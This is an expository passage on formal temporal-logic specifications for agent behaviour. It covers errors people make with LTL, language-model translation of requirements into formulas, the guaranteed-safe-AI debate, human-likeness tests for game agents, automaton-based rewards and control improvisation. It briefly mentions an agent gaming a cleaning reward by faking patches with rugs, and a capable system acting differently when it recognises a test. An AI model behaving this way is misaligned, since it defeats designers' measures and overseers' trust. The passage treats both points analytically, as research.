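If a designer stopped each run after K penalised events, at most K of the patches that disappeared would be fakes. Osei instead used a fixed penalty and demonstrations of honest cleaning. The new agent also scored 23, but it used no rugs and delivered two patches. The equation works because the grid allows only two tricks and Osei knew both. In a richer environment, the designer would have to think of every trick first.

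The model of the environment can also be wrong. If the model of the corridor leaves out two-cell slips, a model checker will find that the direct guard reaches the coin with probability 1. A designer may also fail to notice that two formulas differ, because they agree on every run possible in the environment. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, give an example from *Taxi*, a standard test environment. "Eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger, then deliver" agree there because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. If a later version let a passenger start in the taxi, only the second formula would still require a pickup.

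### How well people read and write formulas

One defence against such mistakes is to have people inspect the formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began to study this after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining LTL at a research talk and hardly anyone noticed. In a first round, 90 students wrote questions for each other and answered them, which gave the researchers a list of likely misconceptions. Three further rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about simple devices, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The shares of wrong answers were:

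| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For example, half of the no-reversal rule is G(left → ¬X right), and without the G it restricts only the guard's first two actions. When reading formulas, about half of the 57 students thought that "until" allows its second condition to never become true. They would expect ¬lava U coin to allow a guard that paces forever without ever reaching the coin. These error rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers kept the questions that had exposed the most misconceptions.

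Still, such errors do get into published research. Verma and colleagues wanted an agent to visit the top-right corner (t) only once, and wrote F(t ∧ X ¬F t). That formula is true whenever the agent makes a last visit, no matter how many it made before. Greenman and colleagues include the same confusion among their examples, with the correct version F t ∧ G(t → X G ¬t).

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) set a harder task in *STL*. They showed 62 adults a starting position in a grid game of capture the flag and an STL specification for one team's plans. The participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for each correct answer.

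In a study by Siu and colleagues, participants judging whether specifications were valid got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and wrong about those that allowed a loss. Rewriting the formula as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable, none of which had tested this on anyone but its authors.

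A model checker can search all the plans, so nobody has to do this task by hand, but somebody still has to give it a correct formula for "winning". That formula is easy to write for a game of capture the flag, but for a guard that should look natural, writing it is most of the work.

### Translation by language models

Experts write most specifications by hand, often starting from a catalogue of common patterns such as "whenever a happens, b follows". Newcomb and Ochoa note that such experts are scarce and expensive, so many organisations formalise only a few requirements, or none. A cheaper way is for a designer to write the requirement in English and have a language model translate it into a formal specification.

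The resulting formulas are nearly always well-formed but often have the wrong meaning. The translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produces valid LTL 93.7% of the time. Its output has the intended meaning 27.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the best of the older general-purpose models in the same test.

Other studies report higher accuracy. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) used 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from software documents and had six models translate each one five times. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), Bayat, Ozay and colleagues generated formulas at random, turned them into English with fixed rules and had language models rephrase the result. They also turned formulas into instructions for a robot that moves between coloured regions.

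| Sentences | Model | Formulas with the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace requirements | GPT-4o | 44% |
| Software requirements | GPT-5.2 (best of six) | 83% |
| Software requirements | GPT-5 mini (worst of six) | 63% |
| Random formulas in English | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68–69% |
| Random formulas in English | GPT-5.5 | 63–67% |
| Robot instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |

The figures aren't directly comparable, and newer models would probably do better. In Bayat and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell as formulas became more complex, and the size of the formula's automaton predicted failure better than sentence length did. Many of their random formulas are stranger than anything a designer would want. Flaws in the English also caused some of the errors, and accuracy rose by about ten percentage points when the researchers rewrote 29% of the rephrased sentences by hand.

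A better model can't remove ambiguity from the text. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) discuss the instruction "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. It is unclear whether the robot may pass through AP2 on its way to AP1. The benchmark's official answer allows it, but Saha and colleagues argue that the word "first" should rule it out. They also found other faults in the standard benchmarks. In one benchmark, 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training data.

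The benchmarks are also much easier than real rules. Sentences in one of them average 9 words, whereas sections of Virginia's driving law average 273. Saha and colleagues tested four language-model translators on both. All four produced formulas with the same meaning for 87% of the benchmark sentences, but for only 25% of the laws.

*NeuroSTAR* uses this disagreement. Several translators each propose a formula, and the program converts the formulas to automata to find traces on which they differ. It then judges those traces against the original text and sends the results back to the translators, which revise their formulas. For 89 of 106 laws, the final formula met a condition that every correct translation must meet. The other 17 formulas were therefore wrong, and some of the 89 may be too.

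*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator that uses a small classifier instead of generating text. The classifier answers the designer's multiple-choice questions about an instruction, such as whether it forbids a place and which place it is. The translator can run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. In a test with instructions for a mine rover, it made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate language model fine-tuned for the task. Every formula it produces is well-formed, but if the questions don't cover what the user wants, the formula will be wrong.

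Bayat and colleagues add a safeguard in which a program translates the formula back into English by fixed rules, and the user has to confirm the translation. This should catch gross mistakes, but Siu and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. Their participants did no better with English text than with formulas, and tended to approve whatever they saw.

### Learning from examples

A person who can't write or read a formula may still recognise a bad run. Roy and Huang (a different Roy from the one at Ubisoft) use this to learn a formula in LTL over finite traces. Their method works as follows:

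1. The person labels ten traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with all the labels, and takes the smallest as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival from the list and searches for a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree. If there is none, the two mean the same thing, and it drops the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise it shows the trace to the person. Whatever the answer, either the hypothesis or the rival is now wrong. The program deletes it, along with every other formula that conflicts with the answer. If the hypothesis was wrong, the rival takes its place.
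5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it can't distinguish any remaining formula from the hypothesis.

Suppose a designer wants the guard never to go right immediately after going left. The rule with "always" forbids the trace stay, left, right, but the rule without it allows the trace because it applies only at the first step. When asked about this trace, the designer rejects it, which rules out the version without "always". That one question corrects the most common writing mistake in Greenman and colleagues' study without showing the designer a formula.

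Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, 20 over arbitrary traces and 16 in simple environments such as *Taxi*. The method found a formula equivalent to the target in every run. Including the initial traces, the teacher labelled an average of 16.2 traces for the arbitrary-trace targets and 12.5 for those in the environments. The largest targets took 20.9 labels on average and at most 32, although the program sometimes considered 5.1 million formulas. In the environments, "equivalent" means only that the two formulas agree on every run the environment allows, so the two *Taxi* formulas count as the same.

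The program has to compare the hypothesis with every rival. When it stopped after three rivals that led to no question, it found the target in only 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the environments (five per target), depending on the order in which it tried the rivals. Random testing missed most of these failures, exposing only 21 of 135 wrong formulas with 300 random runs per formula.

The teacher can also give hints, such as "something required is missing". Among hints that narrowed the search, correct ones reduced the number of labels by up to 16%, and wrong ones lowered the success rate to between 54% and 74%.

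All of these results come from a simulated teacher that never mislabels a trace. One wrong label permanently removes the target from the list. A person who mislabels 5% of traces has about a 44% chance of labeling 16 traces correctly. A version for real users would have to repeat questions or tolerate some contradictions. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and a study with people to future work. The program also needs a rough estimate of the target formula's size. Increasing the maximum size by one step raised the number of formulas to 31 million and the running time from about 8 seconds to 70.

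The method can't learn a requirement for variety, because each query covers only one trace. It suits rules like the ban on spinning, where a designer can see the problem in a single run.

*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (Rens, Yang and colleagues, 2022) learns PCTL formulas from an expert's judgments of whether a state will lead to danger within k steps with at least a given probability. These judgments are hard to make. For a threshold of 10%, the expert would have to know that the direct guard is safe in cell 1, where its risk is 9%, and unsafe in cell 2, where it is 10%.

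The paper's introductory example also shows how easily a formula can differ from the sentence it is meant to express. The sentence requires containers of lithium and of water-based substances to be in different trucks "within 20 steps". Under the paper's own definitions, this should be written with "eventually", but the printed formula uses "always", which requires the containers to be in different trucks for all 20 steps.

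### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Skalse and Abate, proposed basing the safety of advanced AI on the same ingredients. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts: a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect the world; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. In the guard example, these are the MDP of the corridor, the formula and the model checker.

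The best argument for the proposal is that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. Ruling out very rare failures takes millions of clean runs, and the result holds only for the conditions of the test. A capable system might also behave differently when it recognises a test. A proof covers every run the model allows. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a simple program can check it, so people don't have to trust the system that found it. They still have to trust the specification and the model, but others can read and criticise both. The model can be inexact, as long as it includes everything that could really happen.

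Critics reply that the specification and the world model are the hard part. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that the AI threats people worry about most are too complex to model well enough for a proof to mean much. Lava is easy to label, but nobody has a label for harm in general. If an assistant writes text for millions of people, whether a paragraph hurts someone depends on who reads it and what they do next, so the world model would have to predict human behaviour. If the model allowed for every possible reaction, no paragraph would be provably safe and the assistant would have to stay silent, just as the guard can never get the coin when its shield is built to allow for three-cell slips.

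Supporters can answer that every safety argument relies on assumptions about how the world works and what counts as harm, and that leaving them unstated doesn't make them more accurate. The proposal also grades each of its three parts on a scale rather than requiring perfection, and a designer can start with narrow systems, such as a controller that may only open and close valves.

Much therefore depends on how much useful work an AI system can do through an interface narrow enough to model. The critics' objection is weak for a valve controller but seems decisive at present for a general assistant, because nobody has written a specification of harm that would support such a proof. Even driving law, which covers one activity and is drafted with care, produced conflicting formulas for three quarters of its sections.

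Work on the proposal has gone furthest on verification. Dalrymple set up the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. The agency also supported work on supermartingale certificates by Bayat and colleagues, including Abate. Work on specifications is less advanced. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no translation method with a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks, and lists provably correct translation as an open problem. Proving a translation correct would require a formal statement of what the user meant, which is what the translation is supposed to produce.

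## What observers find believable, and which of it fits in a formula

A designer needs to know what people notice before writing a rule for natural behaviour. Researchers find this out by showing people clips of agents and asking which ones look human.

### Tests with human judges

These tests adapt one that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and must work out which is which. For agents that move, judges usually watch two clips and pick the one they think a person made. If they can't tell the difference, they pick the agent's clip half the time.

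In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) applied the Turing test to people and agents finding their way through a complex 3D game. They also trained six kinds of classifier to replace the judges. The best ones separated people from agents accurately, but could not reliably predict which of two agents people would find more human-like. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) collected hundreds of judgements about navigation and analysed the reasons people gave. Judges could distinguish the older agents from a person, but not the researchers' own agent.

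Guo and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, hammer in a nail, turn a pen to a given angle and move a ball. The method cuts recordings of people into segments of eight or nine consecutive movements and reduces these to a set of eight or 16 typical segments. The agent learns from reward which segment to choose next, so it can do the task only by moving roughly as people do. For each task, 19 judges compared each of seven agents with a human recording.

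Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, added a second, finer level to the menu and repeated the test with 22 judges. The table shows how often each agent fooled them. IQL, SAC and RLPD are standard learning algorithms.

| Agent | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copying of the recordings | 24% | 24% |
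| IQL | 13% | 13% |
| SAC | 19% | 18% |
| RLPD | 24% | 25% |
| IQL with human segments | 32% | 32% |
| SAC with human segments | 34% | 33% |
| RLPD with human segments | 39% | 37% |
| IQL with two-level segments | – | 38% |
| SAC with two-level segments | – | 34% |
| RLPD with two-level segments | – | 43% |

Human segments clearly help, but the smaller differences are uncertain. In the first study, each agent was judged in 76 comparisons (19 judges and four tasks), so a result of 39% could be off by about 11 percentage points either way. In the second, each agent was judged in about 53 comparisons on average, and the difference between 37% and 43% could easily be chance. Luqman and colleagues call for more judges and formal significance tests. For the seven agents that appear in both studies, the two results differ by at most two points, which is closer than one would expect from samples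 this small.

Both studies also asked judges to rank agents against each other, but the win rates are easy to misread because they depend on which agents were included. In 2025, human recordings won 74% of their comparisons and RLPD with human segments won 71%. In 2026, the same type of agent won only 48%, while human recordings won 71%. The later ranking left out the agents without segments, so there were fewer easy opponents to beat.

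The 2026 clips came from the best five of each agent's 25 runs, chosen for success and similarity to people, so the results describe each agent's best performance. A designer who wants a character to look natural in 95% of its runs would also need judgements of ordinary runs.

### What the judges noticed

The RLPD agent opened the door in 96% of its attempts, but it pressed the handle with the back of its hand while pulling. One judge wrote that "its wrist performed a weird gesture". The agent drove the nail in with one heavy hammer blow, whereas judges expected a light first blow, a pause to aim and then harder blows. They also disliked a finger left sticking out while the hand held a pen, and a hand that approached the ball wrist first.

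Many complaints in Guo and colleagues' study were about simpler failures at the task, such as an agent being unable to lift the hammer or moving away from the ball. An ordinary task specification would catch these without any theory of human movement.

Pace mattered too. People took 451 steps on average to hammer in the nail, but the benchmark stops every run after 200, so an agent that hammers at a human pace will often fail. When Guo and colleagues raised the limit to 450 steps, the success rate of RLPD with human segments rose from 56% to 72%.

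Judges also misjudge human behavior. In the pen task, six judges ranked an agent with human segments as the most human-like, and only two chose the human recording. In the 2026 study, a person moving the ball by remote control overshot the target and corrected twice, and a judge thought a machine was moving it.

*The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) reviews 54 papers on human-like agents. Several concern *Unreal Tournament 2004*, a shooting game that researchers used for a Turing-style contest. Bots in the contest gave themselves away by picking up items without looking at them, getting stuck on walls and repeating the same mistake. In other games, perfect aim and instant reactions are common signs of a bot. Human players wander about and stop to admire the scenery. In a *Diablo* game, players whose character left a trail of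 ice might run around just to draw shapes with it.

The survey also reports a strong correlation between unpredictability and human-like behaviour. In one study of *Street Fighter IV*, an agent that adapted its style to its opponent scored 0.64 for human-likeness on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary bots scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and the best human player scored only 0.67.

Such differences can show only if a game offers enough sensible moves to choose from. Noughts and crosses offers so few that a judge has almost no evidence to use. A guard that steps from cell 2 to the coin also gives a judge almost no evidence, since a person would probably make the same move.

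Świechowski and Ślęzak also trained a neural network to tell people from bots in a tactical war game, using up to 250 successive states of each match. It identified 81% of the human players, and 13% of the players it labelled human were bots. This is a useful test of whether bots play differently from people, but the network may rely on patterns that no spectator would see. Devlin and colleagues' classifiers had much the same limitation. A character meant to convince players therefore doesn't need to fool a program trained on 90,000 matches.

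### Playing like a person and being a convincing character

"Believable" can mean that a person seems to be controlling the character, or that the character itself seems real. The two can conflict. A person playing a castle guard might jump on the tables, or run in circles while waiting for a friend to log in. This behavior would suggest a human player, but it would make the guard unconvincing as a character.

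All the tests above measure the first kind. For the second, Świechowski and Ślęzak cite a list of seven qualities: personality, emotion, self-motivation, change, social relationships, consistency of expression and the illusion of life. In *What Makes Virtual Agents Believable?*, Bogdanovych, Trescak and Simoff (2016) formally defined believability using similar qualities, including personality, emotional state, social relations and awareness. They then showed people short scenes of Aboriginal life around Sydney in 1770, in versions with and without a given feature. People found characters more believable when the characters seemed aware of their surroundings, adapted to changes and had limited resources.

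A definition like this lists what a character must have. A computer can't check it against a trace until somebody also writes the labels, and there is no obvious label for "has a consistent personality". Awareness is easier. "Whenever the shopkeeper sees a theft, it reacts within three seconds" is a formula in signal temporal logic:

G((theft ∧ inView) → F[0,3] react)

A character can satisfy even this formula and still behave absurdly. In the role-playing game *The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim*, players found that they could put a basket over a shopkeeper's head and steal freely. The shopkeeper satisfies the formula because it never sees the theft. The scene is absurd because the shopkeeper doesn't react to the basket, and requiring that reaction takes a separate rule.

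### Which form of requirement each cue needs

Many of the cues are easy to make exact, but they need different forms of requirement. The numbers here are only examples.

| Cue | Form of requirement | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Jerky turning | rule on every trace | never turn by more than 10 degrees in one step |
| Getting stuck on walls | rule on every trace | never push against a wall for 30 steps |
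| Taking items unseen | rule on every trace | look at an item before picking it up |
| Repeating a mistake | rule on every trace | never fall into the same pit three times |
| Glancing about | limit on a rate | look away from the target on 5–15% of steps |
| Perfect aim | limit on a rate | miss at least a fifth of long shots |
| Predictability | condition on the distribution | take no single route in more than half of all runs |

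The first four are safety properties, so a finite monitor can check them. The rule about unseen items needs one bit of memory per item, and the rule about pits needs a small counter for each pit.

Rules that require or forbid an action don't suit glancing about. "Always glance away within ten seconds" would make a character look over its shoulder at regular intervals, and forbidding glances would make it stare. Specifying a rate of glancing lets the agent choose when to glance, though it may choose bad moments.

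Some cues need two forms at once. Suppose a designer wants a character to react no faster than a person, and forbids it to fire within 0.2 seconds of seeing an enemy:

G(enemyAppears → G[0,0.2] ¬fire)

An agent trained to win will probably learn to always fire as soon as the rule permits. Each shot obeys the rule, but after fifty encounters the constant delay gives the agent away as much as an instant reaction would, so the designer also has to require that the delays vary. A program can estimate this variation from one trace if the match contains many encounters, but otherwise it needs several traces.

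Personality may also require several traces, because a timid character should be timid whenever it meets the same sort of danger, and one run may contain only one such meeting. The designer also wants the character's routes to vary from match to match while its temperament stays the same, which is again a condition on a collection of traces.

### Defining human-like play by exclusion

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation by Chiu-Chou Lin, gives a reason to concentrate on prohibitions. Lin draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that games have no one feature in common, only overlapping similarities, like the members of a family. Lin argues that the same is true of human behaviour. Each player occupies some region in the space of possible behaviour, and these regions overlap in places and conflict in others, so no single region contains all human play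 and nothing else.

Combining several people's behaviour doesn't necessarily give human behaviour. If one player passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, an agent that averages their paths walks into the pillar. Copying one player avoids this, but the agent then resembles only that player. It is much easier to agree on what isn't human, such as a camera that shakes constantly or a character that goes round in small loops. Lin calls ruling out such behaviour a "negative definition" of human-likeness.

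The dissertation tests a prohibition on loops that can be written without knowing the game's controls. A network sorts screen images into discrete states, and the agent receives a penalty whenever it returns to a state it visited in the last eight steps, but not for staying in the same state. Lin trained agents on 14 games in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, and compared those given the loop penalty with an ordinary agent and with agents penalized directly for shaking and spinning.

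The direct penalties reduced the measured cost of odd behaviour by between 84% and almost 100%. The loop penalty reduced it by between 7% and 99%, which is less reliable but still notable for a rule that doesn't refer to turning. It raised the score in five games and lowered it in eight. In one maze, the cost fell from 109.3 to 1.1 and the score fell from 16.6 to 0, which is consistent with an agent that hardly moved.

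This is a serious problem for any list of prohibitions. A guard that stands in cell 2 forever never burns, reverses, spins or goes round in a loop, so it passes every test, but nobody would take it for a person. Requiring the guard to reach the coin by a deadline rules out this particular case. But the RLPD agent that hammered in the nail with one blow did its task perfectly and still looked wrong to the judges.

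A supporter of exclusion could add another prohibition, such as "never drive the nail in with a single blow". In principle this always works for faults that show in one trace, since any set of acceptable traces can be described by ruling out all the others. But the method was attractive because a short list of obvious faults would be enough. Driving a nail in with a single blow is not plainly inhuman, since a carpenter might well do it. The longer the list becomes, the more it describes one particular kind of person, so the designer again has to decide which person to imitate.

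Prohibitions can also rule out human behavior. The judge who rejected the human recording objected to a hand that overshot and corrected itself twice. A designer who turned that objection into a rule would forbid something a person had done, although this may be the right choice when play only has to convince an audience.

Finally, no prohibition on single traces can rule out a character that plays every match the same way, so an agent can obey every prohibition without being believable. Lin's experiments measured odd behaviour and scores but not people's opinions of the agents, so they don't show how believable a short list of prohibitions can make play. Such a list is still a sensible place to start, because one glaring fault can reveal that a character is artificial, however natural the rest of its behaviour is.

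### A stealth level as a formula

Researchers have already used temporal logic to train agents that play game levels. Gutiérrez-Sánchez, Gómez-Martín and colleagues, in *AI Behavior Graphs*, give an example from a stealth game, where the player has to sneak past patrolling enemies. The player must reach a switch and then activate it, and no enemy may ever come close:

F(switchClose ∧ X F switchOn) ∧ G ¬enemyClose

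The X means that the switch must be on at some step strictly after the player comes close to it.

The formula is slightly looser than the English description because it doesn't require the player to be the one who turns the switch on. A run would still satisfy the formula if the player visited the switch and walked away, and an enemy then turned it on. This is harmless if only the player can use switches, but the formula doesn't include that condition.

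The automaton for this formula has four states. Rewriting the formula after each step, as in the earlier monitors, gives one state for each form that the remaining requirement can take:

| Remaining requirement | Next event needed | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| the whole formula | the player comes close to the switch | 2 |
| F switchOn ∧ G ¬enemyClose | the switch is on | 1 |
| G ¬enemyClose | none, the goal is complete | 0 |
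| false | none, the run has failed | – |

An enemy coming close leads from any of the first three states to the last.

### From the automaton to a reward

A reward given only at the end would be sparse. Gutiérrez-Sánchez, Gómez-Martín and colleagues (2024) instead reward the agent for progress through the automaton in a later article, *A Progress-Based Algorithm for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Regression Testing*. If N is the largest number of events left in any state from which the agent can still succeed (2 in this example), and d is the number left now, the basic progress is (N − d)/N. While the agent waits in a state, it also gets partial credit of (1 + ρ)/N, where ρ is the robustness of the condition for moving on. Robustness ranges from −1 to 1 here and stays at or below 0 until the condition is true.

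For closeness, they use a curve that equals −1 at the far end of the level and 0 at the distance that counts as close. With these distances set at 10 and 1, the robustness at distance x, for x between 1 and 10, is

ρ = (x² − 20x + 19)/81.

At a distance of 5 this is −56/81, or about −0.69, so the progress is (1 − 0.69)/2, or about 0.15. The agent receives a reward only when its progress exceeds its best so far in the run:

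| Situation | Progress | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 from the switch | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 from the switch | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 2 from the switch | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| back to 4 from the switch | 0.22 | 0 |
| close to the switch | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| switch on | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The rewards add up to 1, apart from rounding, whatever route the agent takes. The agent therefore can't earn more by walking back and forth, a common loophole in rewards for partial progress. However, the method treats all stages as equally large, even if one takes ten times as long as another.

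The agent also receives a small penalty at every step, and these penalties add up to 1 over the time allowed. A total above 0 therefore means success, and an agent that finishes in 30% of the time scores 0.7. A run that times out has a negative total. Breaking the rule about enemies carries an extra penalty, because otherwise an agent that had found no way to finish could avoid further step penalties by getting caught.

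This reward does not reflect how well the agent keeps away from enemies. The condition for moving on is "close to the switch and no enemy close", and its robustness is the smaller of the two parts' values. Until the agent reaches the switch, the first part is at or below 0, while the second is above 0 as long as no enemy is close, so the smaller value is always the one that measures distance to the switch. An agent that passes an enemy just outside the forbidden distance therefore gets the same reward as one that stays far away, although the first would look reckless to a spectator and the second careful.

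### A visual editor and a test of the method

Game designers are unlikely to write such formulas by hand, so Gutiérrez-Sánchez and colleagues built a visual editor for the game engine Unity. The designer connects boxes that stand for temporal operators, such as "eventually" and "always", and for conditions, such as "close to the target". A separate program converts the diagram into an automaton, and the designer then specifies which object in the level is the target and which characters are the enemies. A programmer can add new conditions by writing a short function that returns a robustness value.

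The editor replaces the operators' symbols with boxes that have the same meanings, so a designer can still leave out "always" or misread "until", as people did in Greenman and colleagues' study. The developers expect a learning curve for designers new to temporal logic, and they plan to refine the tool with feedback from the industry.

These agents are meant to test levels. Changing an enemy or obstacle that several levels share can make one of those levels impossible without anyone noticing, and having people replay every level after every change would cost too much. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications for Regression Testing NPCs* (2023) introduced the idea of training an agent from the designer's planned solution to check whether that solution still works.

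In the 2024 article, Gutiérrez-Sánchez and colleagues compared this with an agent that learned from at least 10 to 20 recordings of a human tester. In a tutorial level, the player had to press two buttons in order, then reach the exit by crawling through a gap and making a careful jump. The researchers ran each agent 25 times on each version of the level, without retraining it when the level changed.

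When the shape of some obstacles was changed slightly, the agent trained from the formula did a little worse but still passed consistently. The imitating agent did much worse and would have raised a false alarm. When a second change blocked the corridor completely, both agents and the human tester failed. The automaton recorded which stage the agent had reached, so a designer could see where to look for the problem. An agent rewarded for reaching the goal probably has a stronger incentive to handle a small detour than one rewarded for resembling a recording.

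### A storyteller with a fixed plot

Formulas can also control a character that talks. Rothkopf, Zeng and Santolucito (2025), in *Procedural Adherence and Interpretability Through Neuro-Symbolic Generative Agents*, built an agent that tells interactive adventure stories. The player types what to do next, and a language model writes the next passage. On its own, the model may stop following the plot, so the researchers specified the plot in *temporal stream logic* (TSL), which extends LTL with tests on data of any kind and commands that produce new data.

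In one example, the player may not enter a cave before visiting a market:

¬inCave W inMarket

W is the "weak until" operator. Unlike ordinary "until", it allows the market visit never to happen, as long as the player stays out of the cave. Many of Greenman and colleagues' participants wrongly read ordinary "until" this way. Another formula requires the story to keep returning to both places.

Here inCave is a question that the system puts to a language model about the latest passage. The commands are requests to a language model to write a passage set in a cave or in a market. From the formulas, a program constructs an automaton that chooses the commands, much as a shield comes from solving a game. Each turn then has four steps:

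1. A language model reads the last passage and answers the questions, such as whether the player is in a cave.
2. The automaton uses the answers to choose an instruction for the next passage.
3. A language model receives that instruction, the player's message and a summary of the story.
4. It writes the next passage.

The researchers compared this agent with GPT-4 alone, which received the same rules in plain English. Both played 75 games per task, each 20 passages long, and a single violation made a game count as a failure.

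| Rules | Games without a violation, with automaton | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a town and a market before a cave | 96.0% | 86.6% |
| The same, and start in a forest | 96.0% | 89.3% |
| Town and market first; after three safe choices, go from the cave to a town | 98.7% | 14.7% |
| All of these | 97.3% | 16.0% |

The big difference comes from counting to three. GPT-4 alone lost count of the safe choices in 101 of its 300 games, while the automaton never did. A newer model would surely count better, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the advantage is today.

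The automaton's choices are correct by construction, but only under the assumption that the language model sets a passage in a cave when the system requests it, and only then. The formulas include this assumption explicitly. The language model broke the rules in 9 of the 300 games, for instance by setting a passage in a cave when the system hadn't requested one. Improving the automaton can't prevent that. Rothkopf and colleagues suggest checking each passage and rewriting it if necessary before the player sees it.

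A programmer could also have built these automata by hand, as Rothkopf and colleagues acknowledge, but formulas are easier to combine. Two writers can join their rules with "and", and if the rules conflict, the program reports that no automaton can satisfy them. A language model given conflicting instructions might keep writing without reporting the conflict.

### Adding manner to a task

Both systems specify what happens more than how it looks. An agent could satisfy the stealth formula while hopping sideways to the switch. The storyteller could visit every place in the right order but write poor prose and change the shopkeeper's personality in every scene.

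Adding a constraint on manner to the stealth level is technically easy. A designer could combine the level's formula with the rule that allows at most one reversal in any four consecutive actions. The stealth automaton has three states in which the run hasn't failed, and the smaller version of the reversal monitor has 11, so the combination needs at most 3 × 11 + 1 = 34 states, including one for failure.

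Gutiérrez-Sánchez and colleagues' algorithm treats breaking any "always" rule as failure, so under a rule against dithering, an agent that dithered once on its way to the switch would fail just as if an enemy had caught it. Ho and colleagues measured shaking in human play and found that people dither too. A designer who wants the agent to look like a person would do better to keep the stealth formula as it is and separately limit how often the agent turns back.

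## Requiring variety and likeness to human play

Maximising reward gives an agent no reason to vary its play. A mix of actions never yields more reward than the best action in it, so an MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises. In the corridor, the direct guard needs one action per run, while the wavering guard, which picks left or right with equal chance at cell 2, needs 2.8 on average. A learner that loses 1 unit of reward per action will therefore soon stop stepping left.

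Programs that compute a policy from a logical formula have the same limitation. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes a drone that must visit four places within ten minutes without crashing. Many routes meet these requirements, but such a program may return a controller that always flies the same one. A designer who wants variety has to include it in the specification.

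### Control improvisation

The standard way to do this comes from music. A program that improvises on a jazz tune should respect the harmony, stay recognisably close to the tune and not play the same solo every time. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, turned these wishes into a precise problem. Let I be the set of sequences that satisfy a hard rule and have a permitted length, and let A be the part of I that also satisfies a soft rule. An *improviser* is a program that generates sequences at random so that

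- every sequence is in I, so the hard rule always holds;
- the sequence is in A with probability at least 1 − ε, so the soft rule usually holds;
- no sequence has a probability above ρ.

Suppose a guard's patrol has three legs, each to post A or post B, and the guard must visit both posts. Of the eight possible sequences, AAA and BBB break this rule, which leaves six. The designer also wants the patrol to start with A at least 75% of the time, so ε = 0.25. Three of the six patrols do. With ρ = 0.25, there is just enough room:

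| Patrol | Starts with A | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AAB | yes | 0.25 |
| ABA | yes | 0.25 |
| ABB | yes | 0.25 |
| BAA | no | 0.083 |
| BAB | no | 0.083 |
| BBA | no | 0.083 |

With ρ = 0.2, the three patrols that start with A have a total probability of at most 0.6, so no improviser exists. The designer would have to accept a start at A in only 60% of runs or allow each patrol to occur more often.

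The same reasoning gives the general conditions. The probabilities of the members of I must add up to 1 and none may exceed ρ, so I needs at least 1/ρ members. The probabilities of the members of A must add up to at least 1 − ε, so A needs at least (1 − ε)/ρ members. Fremont and colleagues prove that these two conditions are also sufficient. Their improviser tosses a biased coin to choose between A and the rest of I, then picks a member of the chosen set with equal probability.

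The full definition also allows a lower limit λ on the probability of every sequence in I. This is useful for testing software, where every test should have a chance of occurring. Under this limit, the set I can contain at most 1/λ sequences in total and at most ε/λ outside A. In the patrol example, λ = 0.05 is possible, but λ = 0.1 is not, because the three patrols that start with B would then take up at least 30% of the runs.

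Listing all the sequences quickly becomes impractical, since a patrol of 30 legs has 1,073,741,822 valid versions. But a monitor for the hard rule needs only four states (neither post visited, only A, only B, both). A program can work backwards from the last leg, counting the valid endings from each state. To sample evenly, it then picks each leg with probability proportional to the number of valid patrols that continue that way. In the three-leg patrol, three valid versions start with A. One continues with A and two with B, so after a first A the program picks B with probability 2/3.

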